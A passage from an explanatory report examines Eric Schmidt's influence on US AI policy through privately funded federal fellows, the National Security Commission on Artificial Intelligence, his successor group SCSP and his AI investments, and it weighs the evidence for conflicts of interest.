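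The calculation also assumes that the money was pooled, but Ho's email casts doubt on that because she described Schmidt Futures as the funding source for one named man. According to the Tech Transparency Project, another fellow, John Whitmer at the Department of Education, appeared in other professional settings as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow" and also advised Schmidt Futures. If donors supported particular people, Schmidt Futures paid the entire salaries of some fellows and contributed nothing to the rest. The fellows would probably have known whether it was paying them.

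This doesn't show that Schmidt Futures picked anyone. An agency could have chosen Aidinoff and then looked for a donor, and Schmidt Futures's statement that it had "no control over specific appointments" could still be true. Its description of a fund that a neutral party distributes according to need is harder to reconcile with the email. The grant agreements between Schmidt Futures and FAS would probably settle the matter, but they are not public.

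In 2021 Schmidt Futures also announced funding for a much larger and more junior group, 400 student interns at federal agencies, through the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes government careers. The internships have drawn far less criticism, probably because interns rarely decide policy.

### What the fellows worked on

Few of the known posts had anything to do with AI. The table combines details from Politico's reporting, the Tech Transparency Project and FAS.

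| Agency | Known fellows | Subject |
|---|---:|---|
| Department of Energy | At least 6 | Mainly clean energy |
| General Services Administration, Office of Evaluation Sciences | At least 6 | Advice to other agencies |
| OSTP | 2 | Not reported; Aidinoff later became acting chief of staff |
| Office of Management and Budget | At least 1 | Hiring technical staff |
| Department of Education | 1 | AI scoring of a national school exam, among other projects |
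| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 1 | Immigration policy and AI |

These add up to 17, and two of them clearly involved AI. The total is only a rough guide because the sources date from different months and may not describe exactly the same group. These accounts don't list a subject for at least seven other fellows, some of whom may also have worked on AI.

Whitmer's post shows how varied the AI work could be. He was the first Impact Fellow to serve in government, according to *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, the Federation of American Scientists' interview with him. Before ChatGPT existed, he studied whether AI could score the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren. This work seems unlikely to have helped Schmidt's investments much.

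The immigration post is a more plausible concern. FAS said the purpose of the post was to study how immigration policy and AI could advance national security and economic growth, and Schmidt has often argued that the US should admit more technical experts. He had also invested in Rebellion Defense, which develops military AI. The Tech Transparency Project claims that Rebellion "appears to have contracts" with the immigration agency. Its evidence is an interview in which a company engineer recalled meeting some of the founders while working with the agency, which shows a professional connection but doesn't establish that Rebellion had a contract.

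Counting AI posts misses other ways a fellow could affect Schmidt's interests. OSTP was considering how to regulate AI, and a senior aide there could influence that work without AI in their job title. Schmidt also had money in clean energy companies, including the battery maker Amprius, while at least six fellows worked at the Energy Department. But neither Grassley nor the Tech Transparency Project identifies a decision by a fellow that benefited one of Schmidt's companies.

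The Day One Project's policy work may have offered a more direct route to influence. Schmidt Futures paid for a Day One effort to rethink the Defense Department's budgeting, and the planned results included lists of candidates for a commission and its staff. The project also proposed a bioeconomy unit within the Commerce Department, similar to one Schmidt Futures proposed in its own April 2022 report. Officials could ignore such suggestions, but a donor that helps write the proposal and the list of candidates has a say in both the policy and who is chosen to work on it.

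### The dispute over influence

Schmidt Futures defended the practice mainly as long-standing and lawful. It called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and said that for more than 25 years the government had used pooled philanthropic money for staff.

OSTP has long depended on borrowed staff. It had 136 people in October 2022, while its own budget for that fiscal year covered the equivalent of about 42 full-time jobs. Roughly two-thirds of the staff were therefore on other arrangements, similar to the share under Presidents Clinton and Obama, according to Blevins and Roan.

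But most borrowed staff need not be privately paid. Many are detailees, civil servants on loan from other federal agencies, which usually keep paying them. In February 2020, under President Trump, OSTP had 34 detailees, four people on IPA assignments and five fellows in a workforce of 71. So at most nine of the 71 worked under the two arrangements through which outside organisations commonly pay salaries. By July 2023, OSTP had not published the equivalent figures for the Biden years, so outsiders could not check whether privately paid staff had become more common.

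Schmidt Futures also cited the 1976 law that created OSTP, which calls for the director to use the staff and services of private organisations that consent. The law does not remove the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. In December 2022, Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and that the fellows' work was for the public's benefit. The White House denied that he was influencing policy and pointed to its ethics rules.

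Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Politico that he could think of no one else trying to influence AI policy as much as Schmidt was. He also thought the government had invested much more in expanding its use of AI than in limiting harmful uses. His criticism covers all of Schmidt's work in Washington, including the federal AI commission Schmidt chaired, so it doesn't depend on how many salaries Schmidt Futures paid.

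Winters made a related argument for EPIC in April 2022. Schmidt had invested in AI companies, including SandboxAQ and Abacus.AI, and the policies he recommended would put public money into AI. EPIC believed federal policy already favoured developing AI over protecting people from its harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Winters wanted Congress to pay for more oversight so that the government would not rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest.

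EPIC and Schmidt Futures agree that the government spends too little on its own expertise, but they disagree about who should make up the shortfall in the meantime. EPIC has the better argument about donors with large AI holdings. Even if nobody asks for a favour, an official who works on AI rules may hesitate to upset the donor who funds their salary, and the public has no way to tell whether this has happened. An independent fund with many donors reduces the problem, but only if the donors don't know whose salaries they are paying.

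### What happened afterwards

Kalil had already left OSTP when the first article appeared. He had worked there as an unpaid consultant while still employed at Schmidt Futures, and left after ethics complaints, according to Politico.

The reporting also came up in Congress. In July 2022, when the Senate considered Arati Prabhakar as Lander's permanent successor, Republican Senator Roger Wicker praised philanthropy for science but found "something unseemly" in a billionaire's foundation indirectly paying OSTP's staff. The Senate Commerce Committee published his remarks.

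Grassley went further in January 2023 and wrote to ten federal departments, agencies and offices, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter item from COSSA, an association of social science groups. His letter to Prabhakar argued that IPA assignments must serve "a sound public purpose", which does not include the interests of companies or their shareholders.

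Grassley made six requests, with a deadline of 24 January. He asked for the names and duties of everyone at OSTP on an IPA assignment, and a separate list of those FAS paid. He also asked for the written agreements that agencies must prepare for each assignment, which cover its goals, pay, supervision and conflict of interest rules. Finally, he requested OSTP's records on Schmidt, its communications with his organisations and FAS, and a description of how it checked candidates for conflicts.

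Those documents could have settled most of the open questions, including who arranged Aidinoff's funding. No agency appears to have replied publicly. COSSA had doubted that the inquiry would get far, because Democrats controlled the Senate.

That July, Blevins and Roan set out several options for Congress. It could bar people on IPA assignments from making policy, require OSTP to disclose which nonprofits paid its staff, or fund more permanent jobs. It could also ask other agencies to lend more staff, though they might favour their home agencies. A ban on policymaking would reduce the risk of conflicts of interest but make it harder to recruit experts, since many join to work on policy.

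FAS's fellowships kept growing, and by the end of its 2023 fiscal year in June, FAS had placed 50 fellows in federal agencies, according to Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, which draws on FAS's tax returns. FAS had also won its largest federal grant ever, from the Department of Agriculture, to run a fellowship on food systems. This public money probably reduced Schmidt Futures' share of the fellowship budget.

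The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still presented the Impact Fellowship as one of its main achievements when it marked its 80th anniversary in 2025. Its senior fellows that year were a separate group who developed policy ideas with FAS staff. FAS has not published how many Impact Fellows are working in agencies in 2026, and it is unclear whether any Schmidt organisation still helps pay for them.

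## The federal AI commission, its private successor and Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's most direct role in AI policy was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in August 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national security. He chaired the commission until it closed in October 2021, and he and entities connected to him kept investing in AI companies during that time. He then set up a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue the commission's work.

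### How the commission's advice became law

The defence and commerce secretaries and senior members of six congressional committees appointed the commission's 15 members. EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission for its records, lists several members who worked for companies that sell computing to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. Other members besides Schmidt therefore had a financial interest in AI, and Congress must have expected some conflicts of interest when it asked the industry for advice.

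The commission could not pass laws or award contracts, so its influence depended on Congress. It made its advice easy to adopt by drafting legislation, and Congress copied some passages into its annual defence bills. In 2021 Schmidt described the drafts as about a hundred pages of legislation that lawmakers could simply pass, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet.

In its final report, approved on 1 March 2021, the commission called for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and for annual spending on that research to reach $32 billion by 2026. The annual target was more than five times the $6 billion that Winters cites as an estimate for 2021.

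That September the commission said on Twitter that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills". Schmidt said it had helped get a single bill "modified by $200 billion", a remark that Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, quoted in a letter to the defence secretary. She also wrote that the Senate's defence bill for 2023 set aside an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations, a much smaller figure that is easier to verify.

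Schmidt's figure of $200 billion probably overstates his influence, because many in Congress already wanted to spend more on competing with China. But since he claimed that much influence, he can hardly argue that his advice was too minor for his investments to matter.

### What EPIC's lawsuit revealed

The commission met in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden held that the commission was a federal agency and had to release records on request. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to announce its meetings and open them to the public. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

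Emails that EPIC (2020) obtained show how the commission courted Congress. Its staff met aides to the leaders of both parties and arranged briefings on AI for House and Senate staff in June 2019. Schmidt and his vice-chairman, Robert Work, later thanked two of the aides and told them, "You are our most important customer."

In April 2019 the office of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, sent Schmidt a draft bill and asked for his thoughts. The bill would have given a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation $100 billion over five years, with AI first on a list of ten subjects. Schmidt asked the commission's staff to help with a written reply and to see whether they could help Schumer's office "with priorities". Congress created a technology directorate at the foundation in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which also subsidised American chip factories.

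Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping the chip legislation, and that his investments could benefit. The emails support part of this, since they show that he had early access to a related proposal. They also show that the draft already included the directorate and its budget when Schumer's office sent it. But the office called the draft a work in progress, and the emails don't show whether Schmidt's advice changed it.

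The records contain much less about Schmidt's investments. His ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, when such forms seldom exceed a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). Winters notes that the government withheld all 38 pages, so EPIC learned only that Schmidt had a great deal to disclose. Part-time federal advisers like Schmidt usually file confidential reports, while senior officials' reports are public.

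### The CNBC and Protocol investigations

In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Schmidt had disclosed his investments to the government confidentially. CNBC found no sign that he had broken a rule, but Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

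Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a government adviser to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The term generally covers contracts, legal cases and policies aimed at specific companies or a narrow group of them. It usually doesn't cover broad policy, so an adviser with dozens of AI investments could lawfully urge the government to spend billions more on AI research.

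CNBC took its count from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. Like the family office rankings, the count leaves out deal size. Its "connected entities" can also include venture funds that Schmidt did not manage. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a separate count of at least 57 AI investments, which covers investments by his own venture funds and by others in which he only has a stake.

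CNBC identified one company in which Schmidt had invested personally, Beacon, which uses AI in software for companies that ship freight. Warren notes that Schmidt told the government about this investment, but that the public did not learn until 2022 that it was connected to his official work.

A week after CNBC's article, Kate Kaye of the technology news site Protocol reported on Innovation Endeavors, the venture firm Schmidt co-founded. According to Warren's summary, Kaye found that the firm had invested in companies with multimillion-dollar federal contracts, and that some of the investments and contracts dated from Schmidt's time as an adviser. One of the companies was Rebellion Defense, which the US Air Force selected to compete for up to $950 million of work on a system for sharing battlefield data. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,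 while Schmidt chaired the commission.

The $950 million is a ceiling, and Rebellion may have received far less. The commission also had no part in awarding the contracts. But Schmidt had also become the first chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016. Warren cites an earlier ProPublica investigation, which reported that the board's members could visit almost any defence site and talk to almost anyone there. An investor with that access could learn what the military wanted to buy before his competitors did, even if he never discussed a contract.

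Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received a waiver from ethics rules, whether anyone had told him to sell an investment or step back from a decision, and whether officials knew what Innovation Endeavors owned. Those are the right questions, because the system worked only if officials did more than file his 38 pages. They also had to review each holding and keep Schmidt away from related decisions, and if they did, it was out of public view.

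The Bull Moose Project offers a more specific example. The commission's final report praised Covariant, a robotics start-up, as one of the companies that could "win the market" for industrial AI software. Radical Ventures, the Toronto firm, had invested in Covariant in 2020 and 2021, and Schmidt has invested in Radical. However, the Radical fund that his family office is known to have backed did not launch until 2023, two years after the commission's report. He had a stake in Covariant's success at the time only if he had also invested in an earlier fund.

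### The Hillhouse investment

Most of these investments were in American companies, which would benefit if Washington spent more to compete with China. But according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an April 2024 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a Schmidt charity called the Fund for Strategic Innovation put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Gaoling collects investors' money and passes it to a larger fund run by the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. The charity still had more than $16 million there, according to its latest tax return when the report was published.

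Hillhouse has backed many Chinese AI companies. The Tech Transparency Project lists the e-commerce company Alibaba and the search company Baidu among the larger fund's investments. It also reports that Hillhouse led a $55 million round for Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. SCSP declined to comment to the project, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

The tax returns are good evidence that the Schmidt fund owned a stake in the feeder, but they don't show that Schmidt chose any of the Chinese companies. The report overstates the connection when it suggests that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding SCSP, which belongs to the same Schmidt charity. A return on an investment is not a donation, and it gives those companies no influence over SCSP.

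The Tech Transparency Project's emails about a trip to China raise a more serious ethical problem, because federal ethics rules bar advisers from using government staff for personal business. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China about AI "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission said they would be happy to help, and the Schmidt Futures employee began assigning tasks, including a page on interesting companies in Beijing.

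Schmidt flew to China that November. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI, and appeared at an event with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. The emails do not show whether the commission's staff arranged or suggested either meeting. According to a Chinese summary of another meeting, Schmidt told Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, that the US should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

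### Where Hillspire appears

Hillspire is almost absent from this account. Warren's letter, Winters' article, the Hillhouse report and the commission emails from spring 2019 do not mention it. They name Schmidt himself, Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt Futures or the Fund for Strategic Innovation.

*Eric Schmidt Inc* (2023), a critical report, calls Hillspire Schmidt's main investment vehicle. The Bull Moose Project published it. According to a Fox News article in the Sherbrooke Record, the group is a nonprofit that wants to develop "America First" leaders and policies. It drew on tax records and financial disclosures, but it also campaigns against Schmidt's influence. The report's description of Hillspire is plausible, but it does not show that Hillspire made any of the 50 or so investments in CNBC's count.

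Schmidt's own disclosure form is a better source. When he testified to a House committee on China in May 2023, he had to declare any organisation with an interest in the subject in which he held a position of trust, such as director or adviser. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Schmidt (2023) named Hillspire, LLC first, followed by SandboxAQ, the data company Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense. He also listed several charities, including the Fund for Strategic Innovation. The form is evidence that the family office is named Hillspire, LLC, and shows that Schmidt considered it relevant to a hearing about competition with China.

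However, the form covers positions but not shareholdings, so Schmidt could leave out any company in which he was only an investor. He wrote that he had "numerous investments", some through funds that other people managed, but did not list them. He would not have had to list his reported stake in Anthropic on the form.

### The commission's private successor

Schmidt was testifying for SCSP, which he had set up in October 2021 with Work and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. They modelled it on a 1950s Rockefeller project that planned American strategy for the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had directed the original and lent his name to the new one. At least a dozen of the commission's staff moved to SCSP, including Bajraktari, who runs it. Campaign for Accountability goes further, saying that Schmidt hired most of the commission's staff.

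SCSP's money comes mainly from Schmidt. Fortune (2025) describes it as a subsidiary of the Fund for Strategic Innovation, with Schmidt as its chair and major funder. This gives him more control than he had at the commission, where he was one of 15 members and Congress set the subject. SCSP also has to disclose less, because the two rulings that EPIC won apply to government bodies. It can meet in private and withhold its emails, although many of the same people are doing similar work.

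Winters cites an SCSP blog post from the group's first months that dismissed protective AI rules as "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". In September 2022, SCSP published a report on competition with China.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's most visible work in 2025 was the AI+ Expo in Washington in June, where technology companies, military officials and politicians met. Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, gave a keynote speech and told Fortune that he wanted to meet the people who decide where AI companies build. A second Fortune article (2025) describes the event as an expression of Schmidt's view that AI, business, geopolitics and defence belong together.

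According to the same article, Anthropic announced models for US national security customers that week. An event that encourages agencies to buy AI could help Anthropic, and therefore Schmidt, but it could equally help competitors in which he has no stake. The benefit to him is real but indirect, much like that from the commission's call for research money.

### How Schmidt's policy views have changed

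In a December 2021 interview that the Tech Transparency Project quotes, Schmidt asked why the US shouldn't "wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI. He thought early rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead.

He gave much the same reason in 2023 for opposing a pause in AI development. That March, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to developing more powerful AI systems. Prakash (2023) reported Schmidt's opposition in April, and the Tech Transparency Project quotes him as saying that a halt would "simply benefit China". A month later he argued that industry should take the lead in setting limits, according to Hetzner (2023).

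By March 2025 Schmidt was warning about the AI race. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper opposes a government crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Fortune (2025) compares such a programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

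The paper objects that other countries would try to stop such a project. If China believed that the US was about to gain permanent dominance through AI, it might sabotage the American project with cyberattacks, or even bomb data centres. The US might do the same to a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make the standoff stable, partly by being more open about what they are building, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

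This is a smaller change than it first appears. Schmidt had already argued in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that rival countries should explore limits on AI capabilities while they competed. *Superintelligence Strategy* still supports keeping the US competitive and does not call for American companies to stop developing AI. It mainly argues against a state-run project, which could have pushed aside the private companies in which Schmidt invests.

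### Did the investments drive the advice?

Critics suspect self-interest because Schmidt invested in AI and then told the government to spend more on it. But he would also have done both if he sincerely believed that AI would decide the contest with China. Either motive could explain his opposition to a pause and to early regulation. The most useful evidence of his motives comes from cases where his beliefs and financial interests conflict, or where he did not expect an audience.

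A harder American line on China could have reduced the value of Schmidt's Hillhouse investment. The commission still took a harder line, and even cited Hillhouse, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of the competition the West faced. This is evidence against the idea that Schmidt shaped his advice to protect every investment, but not strong evidence, because the $17 million investment was trivial for him and his American investments were probably worth far more.

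Schmidt's private comments on a draft commission paper did more than stress the threat from China. He made them in an August 2019 email that EPIC (2021) obtained, four months before a court ruled that the commission's records were open to the public. He rejected a suggestion that the US had lost its lead in genomics. He defended admitting foreign students, including Chinese ones, arguing that the talent they brought outweighed the knowledge some would take home. He also wanted the paper to state that people would have to supervise AI systems, and he suggested a national plan in case overseas chip supplies were cut off.

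These comments match his public statements, so he probably did not invent his concern about China to sell AI. He also spent money on the subject with no obvious return. According to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), he assembled a working group on China and technology in 2020 to inform the next administration, and funded other people's work on the subject through Schmidt Futures. Still, an investor can sincerely hold a view that also suits his portfolio. Technology companies, for example, want to hire foreign graduates.

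The content of the final report is also mixed. Winters accuses the commission of paying "lip service" to privacy and accountability. Yet in its own account of the lawsuit, EPIC credits the commission with recommending risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and stronger powers for a federal privacy board. EPIC's better complaint is that the commission proposed no binding limits on how AI could be used and did not support a ban on autonomous weapons. The commission probably would not have recommended an auditor if it had cared only about sales, but it might have gone further under a less invested chairman.

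The evidence suggests that Schmidt's advice was sincere rather than a scheme to make money, but that doesn't settle the ethical question. Someone who has invested a fortune in AI may sincerely overestimate what it can do, or give too little thought to the case for slowing down, and neither he nor anyone else could easily detect the bias. This is why conflict-of-interest rules are based on an adviser's holdings rather than his beliefs. Warren's proposed Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would make agencies publish ethics information about their advisers, including the matters from which they had to recuse themselves. If that rule had applied in 2021, readers of the commission's report could have judged Schmidt's advice knowing at least some of his interests.
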